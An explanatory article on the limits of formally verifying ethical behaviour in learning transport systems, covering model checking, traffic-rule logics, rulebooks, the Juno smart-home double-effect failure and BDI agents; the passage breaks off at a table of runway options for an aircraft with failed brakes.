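# Can Learning Decision-Makers in Trains, Cars and Aircraft Be Proved to Behave Ethically? What Formal Verification Can and Cannot Establish

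## What is a learning component in transport, and what would a proof of its ethical behaviour have to show?

Formal verification of ethical behaviour is the attempt to prove mathematically, before a machine enters service, that it will treat people as a stated ethical policy requires. In transport, this concerns the parts of trains, cars and aircraft that make decisions on which lives depend, such as when to brake or where to stop in an emergency. Mathematical proof is an established tool in railway signalling and flight control, where programmers write every rule the equipment follows. Some newer parts are learning components, which get their behaviour from data or experience. Engineers give a program many examples, or let it try out actions in simulation, while an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Engineers cannot read the component's rules because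 nobody wrote them, and no complete proof exists that such a component behaves ethically.

German railways are developing a learning component for driverless trains. Sensors at the front of the train have to detect objects near the track, and an AI then has to judge whether each object belongs there or could be a danger, as Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Digital twin for incident simulation* explains. (Digitale Schiene Deutschland is the German rail sector's digitalisation programme; the project runs from 2021 to 2026.) The rule "brake if the object is dangerous" takes one line of code, but the AI has to learn from training which objects are dangerous, and the range of things that can turn up on a railway is very wide. Many of these situations are too hazardous to stage on a real test track, so Digitale Schiene Deutschland simulates them, for example by flooding a stretch of virtual line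 to see how the system responds.

### Holons, frozen components and continued learning

Engineers who study self-governing parts inside larger systems often call them holons. Arthur Koestler coined the word in 1967 from the Greek *holos*, "whole", and the ending *-on*, which suggests a part. In *Some general properties of self-regulating open hierarchic order (SOHO)*, Koestler (1969) argued that an organism is a hierarchy of sub-wholes, each independent in some respects and dependent in others. In his account, a fixed set of rules, the "canon", defines the steps open to a holon, and a flexible strategy selects one of them according to circumstances.

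A train's controller fits the description well. It sits above the brakes, doors and motors, each of which has a small controller of its own, and below the traffic control centre. Signals and speed limits are its canon, and within them it can choose when to coast and how hard to brake. Koestler was writing about living things and societies, but his division also applies to machines that learn, where programmers usually write the canon and training supplies the strategy.

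Control engineers took up the idea mainly for factories. In a review of that work, *Industry 4.0*, Derigent, Cardin and Trentesaux (2020) describe a holon as a communicating, decision-making unit with a physical and a digital side, which contains smaller holons and belongs to a larger one. Its autonomy is its freedom to decide, which a higher holon can widen or narrow during operation. Ashfaq, Sadik and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Enhanced Holonic Architecture for Self-Adaptive System of Systems*, apply the idea to a trip across a city by car, air taxi and car again. One holon plans the whole journey, others handle the driving and flying legs, and a leg breaks down further into steps as small as driving fifty metres along a street. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, does the reasoning inside each holon, so there would be a learning component at every level of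 the trip. The paper proposes this design but leaves its evaluation to later work. Valette (2022), in *Toward an anthropocentric approach for intelligent manufacturing systems' control architectures*, found holonic control in general hardly present in industry after twenty years of research.

What can be proved about a learning component depends heavily on when the learning stops. If the developers of the German object detector finish its training, fix its internal numbers and install the same program on every train, the detector is a frozen component. It may be hard to understand, but it stays the same while engineers examine it. With continued learning, a component keeps changing in service. A detector that kept adjusting itself to the line it ran on would by winter differ from the program that engineers had approved in spring. As a middle course, engineers can collect data from the trains,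 retrain the program in the office and send out a new version. Each version is frozen, but it is a different component from the last.

According to Derigent and colleagues, a holon needs to learn because its surroundings change in ways that designers can hardly predict, and the goals they gave it may stop making sense. They add that combining holons creates a complication, because groups show emergent behaviour, meaning patterns that nobody programmed into any single member. In some factory designs, for instance, the holons that represent products steer away from a broken machine and return to it after the repair. This behaviour is useful, but other emergent patterns end in deadlock.

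### What a formal proof is

Formal verification is mathematical proof that a model of a system satisfies a precisely stated requirement in every case the model allows. The requirement is the specification. A level crossing gives a small example:

In a model of a railway crossing, the train is far away, near, or on the crossing, and the barrier is up or down. The specification is that the barrier is down whenever the train is on the crossing.

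Model checking is an automatic search through all the states a model can reach, looking for a violation of the specification. A simple model of a railway crossing has three train positions (far away, near, on the crossing) and two barrier positions (up, down), which make six possible states. Only one of them violates the specification, the state with the train on the crossing and the barrier up. In this model, the barrier drops when a train comes near, a signal holds the train until the barrier is down, and the barrier rises only once the train is far away again. Starting from "far away, barrier up", the search reaches only the five permitted states, which proves that the model meets the specification. Without the signal, the search finds a path to the violation (far, near, on the crossing, with the barrier up throughout), which the engineer receives as a counterexample.

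A test run checks some cases, whereas a proof covers every case in the model. If a lorry has snapped off the barrier, the crossing is in none of the model's six states, so the proof does not apply. Learning components are harder to verify because a camera image can take more values than any search could list, and the network that processes it has no short table of rules to search. Researchers have, however, proved narrower properties of networks after training has stopped.

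In 2020, Derigent and colleagues listed formal proof for holons as a direction for future research. Existing designs mix general content with details of one plant, so they first wanted general models of structure and behaviour. Engineers would then generate a working control system from these models, try to prove chosen properties of it, and revise the models where necessary. Their motive was partly ethical. They argued that proving how a system behaves is a first step towards settling who is responsible after an incident, and they listed ensuring that holons behave ethically when dealing with people among the urgent research topics.

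### Safety and ethical behaviour

The level crossing specification is about safety, which means avoiding harm. Ethical behaviour also requires choosing rightly among harms, duties and people when every option is bad in some way. Safety and ethics often require the same action. Rollingstock World's *Deutsche Bahn tests driverless technologies in digital simulation based approach* describes a simulation for the German operator in which a driverless train approaches a car parked on a crossing. The system flashes the headlights, sounds a warning and applies the service brake. If the distance is too short for the service brake, it applies the emergency brake. Each step lowers the risk to anyone in the car and, apart from the jolt of hard braking, does no harm to anyone else.

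Safety and ethics diverge when lowering one person's risk raises another's. For example, an automated car that keeps to one side of its lane, away from a lorry and closer to a small car, protects its own passengers but puts the people in the small car at greater risk. *Ethics and the safety of autonomous systems* (Menon and Alexander, 2018) includes such transfers of risk among the ethical factors in designing autonomous systems and in justifying them as safe. A specification that only forbids collisions does not settle how the car should divide the risk, which is an ethical question even if no crash happens.

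*Ethical governance is essential to building trust in robotics and artificial intelligence* uses the philosopher James Moor's distinction between implicit and explicit ethical agents. An implicit ethical agent is a machine that its makers designed to avoid unethical outcomes. An explicit ethical agent encodes or learns ethical principles and uses them to choose its actions. The train at the crossing is an implicit agent, so a proof that it behaves ethically may look much like a proof of safety. For an explicit agent, a proof could also cover the agent's own ethical reasoning.

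Damien Trentesaux, a control engineer at Valenciennes in northern France, has spent years trying to bring ethics into the engineering of such machines. Trentesaux and Rault (2017), in *Ethical Behaviour of Autonomous Non-Military Cyber-Physical Systems* (systems in which software controls physical equipment), proposed adding "ethicality" to the qualities that engineers already assess under dependability. According to *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making*, their scheme puts safety, security and integrity under ethicality, alongside equitability, altruism and accountability. Altruism is the least familiar of these in engineering. Trentesaux and Karnouskos (2021), in *Engineering ethical behaviors in autonomous industrial cyber-physical human systems*, give examples of it, such as a plant that alerts managers when someone lies motionless on the floor, or one that guides firefighters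 to the wounded. A plant that only sounds the alarm breaks no safety rule, but they ask whether its designers behaved ethically if they could have built in the means to help and did not.

Under their own demanding definition, a system behaves ethically if the behaviour that emerges from it as a whole meets the ethical expectations of everyone its activities involve or affect. They acknowledge that a system can behave badly even if each of its parts behaves well, and that people's expectations will conflict, so somebody has to find a consensus or impose an order of priority.

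### The missing guarantee

In 2017, Trentesaux and Rault wrote that there was "still no proof of guarantee" that autonomous cyber-physical systems are safe and will behave in a non-hazardous way, and they gave this as one reason why industry had adopted so few of them. They attributed the lack of proof mainly to the complexity of systems that learn and whose parts interact and cooperate intensively. Learning makes it hard to predict what any one part will do. Because the parts interact, even a good account of each one would not establish how the group will behave, as the emergent patterns in factories illustrate.

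The statement concerns safety, which is a smaller demand than ethical behaviour. Without a guarantee that a system avoids hazards, nobody can guarantee that it also chooses well among them. But the statement comes from a paper written to open a debate, and it describes what engineers had not achieved by then, without proving that they never could. A later paper, *A Vision of Applied Ethics in Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems*, repeats the point about learning in milder terms, saying that knowledge that keeps evolving makes a system harder to validate during research and development. Automated vehicles have gone on the road anyway. Some had injured people by 2017, and projects go ahead on the basis of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

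### A fire near a tunnel

A well-known railway rule requires an emergency stop in case of fire. Trentesaux and Karnouskos noticed that it leaves the driver to decide when to stop. A driver who sees smoke while the train is on a high bridge or in a tunnel will try to get clear first, because passengers can hardly escape from there. The rule never included that judgement because there was always a driver to make it, but a driverless train needs it in advance. The example came from conversations with people in the industry. Trentesaux and Karnouskos report that these people were concentrating on matters such as image detection and energy management, and paying less attention to the consequences of an autonomous train's decisions.

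Trentesaux and Karnouskos's solution is an "ethical controller" that combines two schools of moral philosophy so that each makes up for the other's weaknesses. Deontologists judge an act by fixed rules. Such rules help lawyers and accident investigators, who can compare what the train did with what the rule required, but no designer can write a rule for every situation or easily show that two rules will never contradict each other. Consequentialists judge an act by its results. This approach can deal with unexpected situations, but its decisions may be hard to explain and depend on how far ahead someone chooses to look.

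The controller first classifies what has happened together with the train's state, then follows one of three strategies. In a normal situation with no ethical risk, it leaves the train to conventional control, with a safety filter that, for example, caps the speed. If it recognises the situation and people are at risk, it applies the deontological rules. If these permit several actions, or none, it simulates the options on a digital twin, a computer model of the train and its surroundings, and compares the consequences. If it cannot classify the situation, it simulates a short list of default actions and chooses the best. Whenever it decides by comparing consequences, it also records how it reached the decision, so that investigators can reconstruct the decision and designers can improve the system.

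In the case study, a fire breaks out on a train with 90 passengers in a tunnel. A conventional design would have one rule, to stop immediately. This train's designers added two equally lawful rules: stop at the end of the tunnel, or stop 300 metres beyond it. Since the rules leave a choice, the controller simulates each option using a digital twin. The simulation starts from the passengers' positions, the train's location and condition, and a map of the line. For an immediate stop, it opens the doors at once and follows the passengers as they look for safe spots in the tunnel. For the other two options, it keeps the doors shut while the train runs on, the fire spreads and people move through the coaches towards the exits. Outside the tunnel, any spot away from the train counts as safe.

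| Where the train stops | Saved | Casualties |
|---|---|---|
| At once, inside the tunnel | 63 | 27 |
| At the end of the tunnel | 84 | 6 |
| 300 m beyond the end | 83 | 7 |

The controller therefore stops the train at the end of the tunnel. Trentesaux and Karnouskos warn readers not to take the results literally, because they kept the models of fire and crowd deliberately simple and meant only to show the controller at work. The twin counts a passenger as dead above a certain temperature and as unharmed below it. It leaves out smoke, although one reason they give for not stopping in a tunnel is the fear that passengers will choke. The last two options differ by only one passenger, and a better model could easily reverse their order. An immediate stop differs from either alternative by at least 20 passengers, so that ranking would hold even if the errors were much larger.

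Little in this demonstration learns. The simulated passengers follow simple programmed reactions, and the choice only requires comparing three totals. However, the paper proposes training the controller offline by trial and error, on automatically generated scenarios that include dilemmas, and updating its classifier for the whole fleet at once, using records of unfamiliar events. It also predicts that later systems will work from goals about what is acceptable instead of explicit rules.

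### Four claims that a full proof would need

A proof that this train behaves ethically in a fire would have to establish that the train's decision follows the stated policy, that the policy is right, that the information it receives is true, and that all three still hold after further learning. The train could fail any one of these conditions while meeting the other three.

The level crossing case bears most closely on whether the decision follows the policy. The policy is to pick the lawful stop with the fewest casualties, and it is easy to prove that a program given 27, 6 and 7 will pick 6. The classifier that runs before this comparison is much harder to verify. If it classifies a burning train in a tunnel as normal operation, the controller never consults the extra rules or runs the simulations, and the train falls back on the conventional immediate stop, with 27 casualties. Trentesaux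 and Karnouskos suggest using formal methods to ensure that at least one rule applies in every situation the classifier recognises. That guarantee would be useful, but it assumes that the classifier has recognised the situation correctly.

All three stops were lawful, so in Koestler's terms the canon left the ethical question to the strategy, and the rules cannot show whether the policy behind that strategy is right. Trentesaux and Karnouskos consider counting lives uncontroversial in a fire. They expect difficulty in other cases because cultures differ, injuries vary in severity, and someone has to decide how far into the future consequences matter. The tunnel case is not straightforward either, because the simulation counts only passengers. If firefighters could work more safely around a train standing 300 metres out in the open than around one at the tunnel mouth, the stop with seven passenger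 deaths might be better under a policy that included the firefighters' lives. A proof can show that the train follows either policy, but not which policy is right.

The decision uses measurements, such as where the fire is and where people are sitting, and forecasts that the twin computes from them. Some of these inputs come from outside the train. Hagenah and Pospisil (2025), in *Adaptable Safety Concepts for Underground Rail, Transit, and Roadway Applications*, argue that driverless operation requires close integration between the railway and the safety systems of its tunnels. A companion case by Trentesaux and Karnouskos shows more clearly how much damage a false input can do. In their simulation, two fires break out at once in a factory with 37 workers. Sounding the alarm and opening all the doors leads to 9 casualties. Directing everyone to the west exit reduces that to 5, but directing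 them to the east exit raises it to 25. If a faulty sensor made the east exit look best, the controller would follow its policy faithfully and still leave the workers far worse off than an ordinary alarm would.

After an unfamiliar event, the designers review the record, define a new type of situation and update the classifier across the fleet. This is good engineering practice, but it replaces the component that the proof was about. The engineers can repeat the proof for each version before releasing it, if they have the time and the tools. A correction that improves the classifier on tunnel fires may also change how it classifies a smoking brake on an open bridge. If the classifier keeps learning in service, passengers could be on board before any engineer has examined such a change.

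## Can ethical behaviour be written down precisely enough to check?

To prove that a machine follows an ethical policy, someone must first write the policy in a form that a program can check. This was easy for the tunnel fire, because the policy only required comparing three casualty figures. Most rules about how to treat other people are vaguer. German traffic law, for instance, allows a driver to overtake only at a speed "substantially higher" than that of the other vehicle, but a program needs a number. To turn such wording into a specification, engineers use formulas about time, rankings of rules, a logic of obligation, or numerical values attached to a model of cause and effect. Whichever they use, they must settle questions that the original wording left open.

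### Traffic rules in temporal logic

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time, with symbols for words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, used it to write down German rules for roads with separate carriageways. They split each rule into a premise, which states when the rule applies, and a conclusion, which states what the driver must then do. Exceptions go into the premise. The law forbids drivers to speed up while someone is overtaking them, which becomes:

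□(right ∧ near → ¬accelerate)

In plain English, the rule is that the car never accelerates while it is to the right of another car and close to it. A program can check this at each step of a recorded journey. For the check, Esterle and colleagues defined "close" as within three metres and "accelerating" as any acceleration above 0.5 metres per second squared.

They took some numbers from court rulings, including the minimum speed advantage of 10 km/h for overtaking lorries, which they also applied to cars. They found no usable threshold for the rule that drivers may pass on the right in dense traffic, so they defined traffic as dense when at least eight vehicles were within 20 metres. They also found two rules that contradict each other. Traffic on the main carriageway has right of way, but where a lane ends, drivers in the next lane must let vehicles in one at a time. The law does not list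 this "zipper merge" as an exception to the right of way, and courts often split the blame when drivers collide there.

Esterle and colleagues then ran their formulas on recorded traffic from Germany and China. About one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. German drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead about 8% of the time, and Chinese drivers about 4%. The researchers also used the recordings to find and correct mistakes in their definitions. A high violation rate may mean that people drive badly, or that the formula is stricter than the law as drivers and courts understand it, and the recordings alone cannot show which.

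Engineers make similar choices about the arithmetic inside a rule. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) turns parts of the British Highway Code into checks for a driving model. It computes the safe distance by multiplying a normal stopping distance by the largest of four factors, for traffic, visibility, road and vehicle. If fog calls for 1.5 times the normal distance and ice for twice, the car would keep twice the distance in icy fog, the same as on ice in clear air. Multiplying the two factors together would give three times the distance. A proof that the car keeps its distance would show only that it follows whichever formula the engineers picked.

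Nobody has written a whole traffic code in this form. Manas, Keser and Knoll's survey, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), describes doing so as arduous and notes that researchers often start with a subset, such as motorway rules. It also points out that rules often conflict in real driving, making it impossible for a car to obey them all.

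### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose an obstacle appears in front of a car that is going too fast to stop, and the only way round is across a double solid line. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the self-driving car company nuTonomy dealt with such cases. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority:

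no collision > no crossing of the double line

The rule against collisions takes priority over the rule against crossing the line, so the car crosses the line to avoid a collision. In general, one outcome is at least as good as another if, wherever it does worse on some rule, it does better on a higher-ranked one. Each outcome gets a score on each rule for how badly it violates that rule. Because the scores reflect the degree of violation, a car that has to break the speed limit does so as briefly as possible, and a car that cannot avoid hitting a person slows down to reduce the energy that reaches the person's body.

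The choice of score can change the decision. In *ScenicRules*, Chang, Beyazit and colleagues (2026) formalised 19 driving objectives and tried two ways of scoring a car that passes too close to others. One uses the worst single moment of the drive, and the other adds up all the moments. A drive with one very near pass may score worse than a drive with many slightly close passes when only the worst moment counts, but better when all the moments are added up.

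An ethical policy is a ranking of the same sort. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (Dennis and Fisher, 2024) defines it as a finite list of ethical principles with an order that compares every pair, although two principles may rank equally. Rulebooks are more permissive because they can leave two rules unranked relative to each other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of such a pair.

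Strict rankings cause a problem when outcomes are uncertain. If avoiding collisions comes first and the car compares risks exactly, any reduction in collision risk, however small, outweighs any delay. Wongpiromsarn's method gives each rule a threshold and treats all risks below it as equally acceptable, so that lower-ranked rules can have some influence. Someone has to set these thresholds, including the acceptable risk of hitting a pedestrian.

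A ranking can also contain an ethical judgement that looks like a technical one. In another example by Censi and colleagues, the car can hit an object in its own lane or swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Their rulebook puts avoiding collisions that are the car's fault ahead of avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane. If this order is strict, the car would accept a severe crash that was someone else's fault to avoid a slight one that was its own. Such a ranking would help the manufacturer in court, but it could leave more people hurt.

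### Obligation and permission

Deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, explain why self-driving cars need it by comparing four statements: the car will change lanes, it can change lanes, it sees to it that it changes lanes, and it ought to change lanes. Ordinary temporal logic does not capture all four. If "always" (□) also stood for "ought", every obligation would be fulfilled automatically, because whatever is always true is true now. Nobody could then state what a car should do after it has failed in a duty. Deontic logic therefore has a separate symbol for "ought":

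⊙[α cstit: ¬φ]

The formula means that car α ought to see to it that φ, where φ is the statement that α does not collide with the car ahead. The letters "cstit" stand for "Chellas sees to it that", after Brian Chellas. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas interpret the formula using a model that branches into possible futures, each with a numerical value. An action is optimal if no alternative beats it whatever the other drivers do. The car ought to ensure something if every optimal action guarantees it.

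Shea-Blymyer and Abbas applied this logic to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules from Intel's Mobileye division. One of these rules is that right of way is given, not taken. Under the obvious formula for this rule, a car that was sliding on a wet road and could not stop before the junction could meet its obligation only by making every other car give way, which it had no power to do. They rewrote the formula so that a car without right of way does not proceed.

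Shea-Blymyer and Abbas traced a second problem to the rules themselves. Under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car only has to avoid accidents between itself and other cars. They showed that the rules therefore permit a self-driving car to help cause an accident between two others, for example by braking repeatedly until the driver behind also brakes and is hit by a third car. Finding such consequences before any car is on the road is a good reason to formalise rules. But they set aside two of the six rules as too vague to formalise, including the one closest to a moral principle, that a driver who can avoid an accident without causing another must do so.

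A simpler use of deontic ideas is to label actions directly. Ghosh and Smith (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Deontic Logic Model for Ethical Decisions*, labelled the movements of an unmanned aircraft at an airport as obligatory, permissible or forbidden. Their program deletes the steps that lead to forbidden actions, and a model checker then checks properties of what remains, such as whether some path ends in take-off. Even with 40 obstacles, each check took less than 0.12 seconds. In this example, however, acting ethically means not hitting an obstacle, and whoever writes the labels decides what counts as ethical before the model checker runs.

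### The smart home that would not evacuate

Another approach gives each outcome a utility, a number for how good or bad it is, and combines these numbers with a model of cause and effect. Gros, Kester and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing ethical challenges in automated vehicles*, want cars to have an explicit ethical goal of this type, built from values that people state. Dennis and Fisher tried utilities in a program called Juno, and one of their examples went wrong.

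The example is a smart home at night with a fire inside. The house can switch on the lights, attempt an evacuation, do both or do neither. A few common-sense causal rules describe what follows. One of them is:

people can see := lights on ∨ daylight

In plain English, people can see if the lights are on or it is daylight. If the house attempts an evacuation and people can see, they leave. They are safe if they leave or if there is no danger in the house. Having the lights on has a utility of -1 because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a utility of +10.

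The house decides by the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology about actions with both good and bad consequences. In Dennis and Fisher's version, an action is permissible if it meets five conditions:

1. The action itself has a utility of at least zero.
2. Every intended consequence has a utility of at least zero.
3. At least one intended consequence has a utility above zero.
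4. No bad consequence is the means to a good one.
5. The utilities of all the consequences add up to more than zero.

With the two utilities above, the options compare as follows.

| What the house does | What happens at night | Total utility |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | People stay in the burning house | 0 |
| Switches on the lights | People can see, but stay | -1 |
| Attempts an evacuation | People cannot see to leave | 0 |
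| Does both | People leave and are safe | 9 |

Doing both is obviously right, and the total utility of 9 satisfies the last condition. But the program also has to check whether a bad consequence is the means to a good one. It identifies causes by removing one thing and testing whether another still happens. Without the lights, people cannot see, so they do not leave the burning house and are not safe. By this test, the lights being on is a cause of people being safe. Since the lights have a utility of -1 and safety has a utility of +10, a bad consequence is the means to a good one. The program therefore rules out switching on the lights, and the evacuation fails.

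Raising the value of safety from 10 to 10,000 would not help, because the ban on bad means applies however large the benefit is. The problem disappears by day because people can see without the lights, so a developer who tested the house only in daylight would have missed it.

Dennis and Fisher use the smart home to argue, against some developers, that such systems still need checking after the people affected, the stakeholders, have seen and approved the values and priorities. Stakeholders could have approved every value in the model and still have got a house that left them in a fire. Every line of the model looks reasonable. Electricity costs something, safety is worth much more, and the causal rules would seem just as sensible in plain language. The fault appears only when someone follows a chain of four causes and applies the ban on bad means to its two ends. Dennis and Fisher missed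 it themselves, and they think many people without training in this kind of reasoning would too.

The repair is not obvious either, and the researchers who built Juno could not agree on one. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a separate, later consequence of the lights being on, so that the penalty would no longer be part of the chain that leads to safety. But whether this works may depend on which version of a rule in their paper is used. The text requires intended consequences to have a utility of at least zero, while the formula requires more than zero. If the lights being on, which is the intended consequence of switching them on, had a utility of exactly zero after the repair, the house could switch them on under the text but not under the formula.

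### Checking the reasoner and checking the rules

Dennis and Fisher conclude that developers can usefully prove two kinds of property. The first is that the program implements its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the option the theory ranks as least unethical. The second is that the program does the right thing in specific scenarios where people have decided the right action beforehand.

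The smart home shows why developers need both kinds of property. Its reasoning could pass a perfect check, because the principle of double effect, applied to this model, forbids using the lights. Only a scenario reveals the fault. Dennis and Fisher tried to verify that the house evacuates whenever there is a fire, day or night, whatever else is true. They used the same approach for an aircraft that had to choose an emergency landing site. The two kinds of property roughly match the older engineering distinction between verification and validation. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, explain that verification shows that a system meets its requirements, while validation shows that the requirements are what people want.

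A model checker can try a scenario with every combination of background facts in the model. But in the smart-home model, the lights always come on when the house switches them on, so the search never covers a fire that has cut the power.

Scenarios also guard against a specification that is satisfied only because nothing happens. For example, a train that never left the depot would satisfy any specification that only listed things a train must not do. *A Computational Ethical Framework for Financial Digital Phenotyping for Mental Health* (2026) sets out ethical rules for systems that use people's financial data in mental health. A solver, which is a program that searches for a situation satisfying a set of logical rules, found that the rules were consistent, but in the situation it produced, no system collected or used any data, nobody withdrew consent and nobody supervised anything. The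 paper therefore also described a violation of each rule, such as using data without valid consent, and the solver confirmed that the rules excluded every one.

### Dilemmas without an agreed answer

Checking a scenario requires someone to know the right answer, and for some scenarios nobody does. In the best-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Dennis and Fisher note that people disagree about many problems of this type, and that small changes in the description greatly change what people think is right. They ask how anyone could write a general property that covers a particular case if nobody can define the correct output for that case.

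Choosing an ethical theory does not settle the disagreement about what a machine should do. Charisi and colleagues point out that a machine with a single theory will work only if that theory gives a conflict-free answer in every situation, which assumes there are no dilemmas. Combining theories may not help. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, argue that the main theories are fundamentally incompatible and often give different answers to the same dilemma. This is a problem for the train controller that Trentesaux and Karnouskos designed, which uses fixed rules in some situations and compares consequences in others. The controller avoids open contradiction by applying the two approaches in a set order, but that order is itself an ethical choice that somebody has to defend.

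Dyoub and Lisi would have experts write rules about ethical risk for one field at a time, rather than work from the theories. The rules are fuzzy, so a risk can be "high" to a degree between 0 and 1. A formal check can then find missing, contradictory, circular or redundant rules. It would catch a conflict like the one between right of way and the zipper merge, but it could not show that the experts had judged the risks correctly.

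The reply to this objection is that dilemmas are a small part of the subject. Almost nobody thinks a car should hit an obstacle to avoid crossing a painted line, or an automated house should let people burn to save electricity. Chang and colleagues tested their objectives and rankings on a public dataset of human preferences between ways of driving, and report that these agreed well with human judgement. This supports the claim that people agree about much of ordinary driving, but it is not evidence about emergencies in which somebody will die whatever the car does.

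A specification can also be useful even if it leaves disputed cases open. Charisi and colleagues mention that Germany's transport ministry planned a basic policy that car designers would have to follow. The policy would put people before property and forbid cars to classify people by features such as age or size. Engineers could check a car against both requirements without knowing whom it should protect when it must hit one of two people.

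Censi and colleagues deliberately leave some questions open. In one of their examples, a car can wait behind an obstacle, squeeze past it within the lane, or go round it across the lane boundary by a shorter or a longer path. Their rulebook ranks getting past the obstacle highest and the length of the path lowest. Staying in the lane and keeping clear of the obstacle rank in between, but neither is ranked against the other. Waiting is therefore the worst option, and the longer detour is worse than the shorter one, but the rulebook leaves open whether the car should squeeze past or take the shorter detour.

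This reply works for proofs, since engineers can prove that the car never picks an option that the rulebook ranks as worse. But the car also has to act when the rulebook doesn't rank the options. Developers at nuTonomy customised the behaviour by resolving these ambiguities until every pair of options had an order. Censi and colleagues would ideally have nationwide regulations, based on public discussion, set the priorities between conflicting rules, but a company's developers will decide whatever the regulations leave open.

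### Ties and labels in Formal Raising

If a program reports the cases that its policy does not settle, people can at least see where the gaps are. Drechsler and Plump (2026), in *Formal Raising*, build this into their method. They propose that explicit, checkable ethical properties should take part in an AI system's development from the start, as well as in its choice of actions. Their sample program ranks protecting life at 100, avoiding serious harm at 90, respecting autonomy at 70, truthfulness at 50 and privacy at 40. It treats non-discrimination as a strict rule, which rejects any action that violates it if another action does not. The numbers only give an order, so life does not count for twice as much as truthfulness. The program compares two actions, a and b, at the highest level where they differ:

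a ≺ b ⇔ V(a) < V(b)

At a given level, action a is ethically preferable to action b exactly when a violates fewer properties. In one example, an attacker asks where somebody is. Telling the truth endangers a life, and lying violates truthfulness, so the program ranks the lie higher. This needs no special exception for lies that save lives, and the output still records that the lie violates truthfulness.

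If two actions violate the same number of properties at every level, the program reports that the ethical model does not determine a choice. Drechsler and Plump argue that an arbitrary tie-break "would give a false impression of ethical certainty". A person can then decide, the developers can add a property, or the system can choose on grounds unrelated to ethics.

In the tunnel fire, people die wherever the train stops. If "endangers life" is a yes-or-no label, it applies to all three stops, and unless they differ in some other way, the method would treat 27 casualties and 6 as a tie. Counting casualties would distinguish them. There would be little time to ask a person to break a tie on a burning train, so ties are easier to deal with in advance. The six properties in the sample program allow only 64 combinations of labels, so engineers could check them all before the system entered service.

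Drechsler and Plump state that a proof holds only relative to the declared ethical model. Two institutions could use the same program with different priorities, get opposite decisions about privacy, and both have a correct proof. The proof also takes the labels as given. In another of their examples, an assistant can either pressure a user emotionally or present the facts, and the program selects the facts because the pressure is labelled as manipulation and as a violation of autonomy. The program cannot check whether those labels describe the conversation correctly. Nor could it check the label "endangers life", which on a driverless train would often depend on a learning component such as the object detector. If the detector mistook a person on the track for a bush, the program would reason correctly from its labels and still wrongly conclude that driving on endangered nobody.

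## What has been proved about ethical choice in systems that do not learn?

Researchers have proved that certain programs always pick the least bad option under a stated ethical policy. Most of these proofs come from the computer scientists Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and their colleagues, who checked the decisions of a simulated unmanned aircraft and of small robots. Programmers wrote each system's decision-making rules by hand. The rules do not change with experience, and a model checker can work through them.

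### Agents built from beliefs, goals and plans

The programs are agents of a type called belief-desire-intention, or BDI. The agent is the part of the software that makes the high-level decisions. Its beliefs are statements that it currently stores as true, which may be incomplete or wrong. Its desires are its long-term goals, and its intentions are the goals it is pursuing now. Programmers also give it plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. A plan for the burning train might look like this:

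fire on board : in tunnel, exit clear ← drive to exit, stop, open doors

If a fire breaks out while the agent believes that the train is in a tunnel and the exit is clear, the agent drives the train to the exit, stops it and opens the doors. In each cycle, the agent updates its beliefs from sensors and messages, selects a plan whose condition those beliefs satisfy, and carries out the plan's next step. Ordinary control software handles the steering and braking.

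This division of labour makes the agent's decisions checkable. A train's speed and position vary continuously, but the agent deals with a limited number of statements, such as "the exit is clear", and either believes each one or does not. A model checker can supply every combination of these beliefs. Dennis and Fisher use Agent Java PathFinder, which runs the agent's program until the program needs outside information, supplies one possible answer and follows the consequences. It then goes back and tries each remaining answer.

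*An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) points out that, for agents written in the language Gwendolen, the checker examines the same code that the agent will run in operation. This removes a common source of error, differences between the model and the program it represents. The agent's surroundings still have to be modelled. Fisher told a workshop that such a check verifies what the agent tries to do and why, not what the whole system does. If the agent orders the train to stop and the brakes fail, the proof about the agent is still correct.

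### An aircraft whose brakes fail

The idea of adding an ethical check to a machine's decisions goes back to the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed for autonomous weapons. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes how the governor intercepts any proposed use of lethal force and vetoes it if it breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet. A veto is less useful for a moving vehicle that has only bad options.

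In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2013) built an agent that ranks its options and allows a harmful one only when it has nothing better. They wrote it in Ethan, a language they based on Gwendolen. In normal operation, an Ethan agent uses its ordinary plans, which its designers assume to be ethical and have already checked against the Rules of the Air, the legal code for pilots. Ethical reasoning starts only if no plan applies or the agent has tried its plans without success. The agent then gets new plans from a separate planner, which labels each with the ethical concerns it might violate.

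In one scenario, an unmanned aircraft is lining up for take-off when its brakes fail. A crewed aircraft is crossing the runway ahead. There are runway lights on both sides, and an airport worker has strayed into the area on the right. The planner offers three routes. Concerns are ranked, and violating a higher-ranked concern is worse.

| Route | Concerns it might violate | Ranks |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to own aircraft, collision with airport hardware | 1 and 2 |
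| Turn right | Damage to own aircraft, collision with people | 1 and 3 |
| Continue straight on | Collision with crewed aircraft | 4 |

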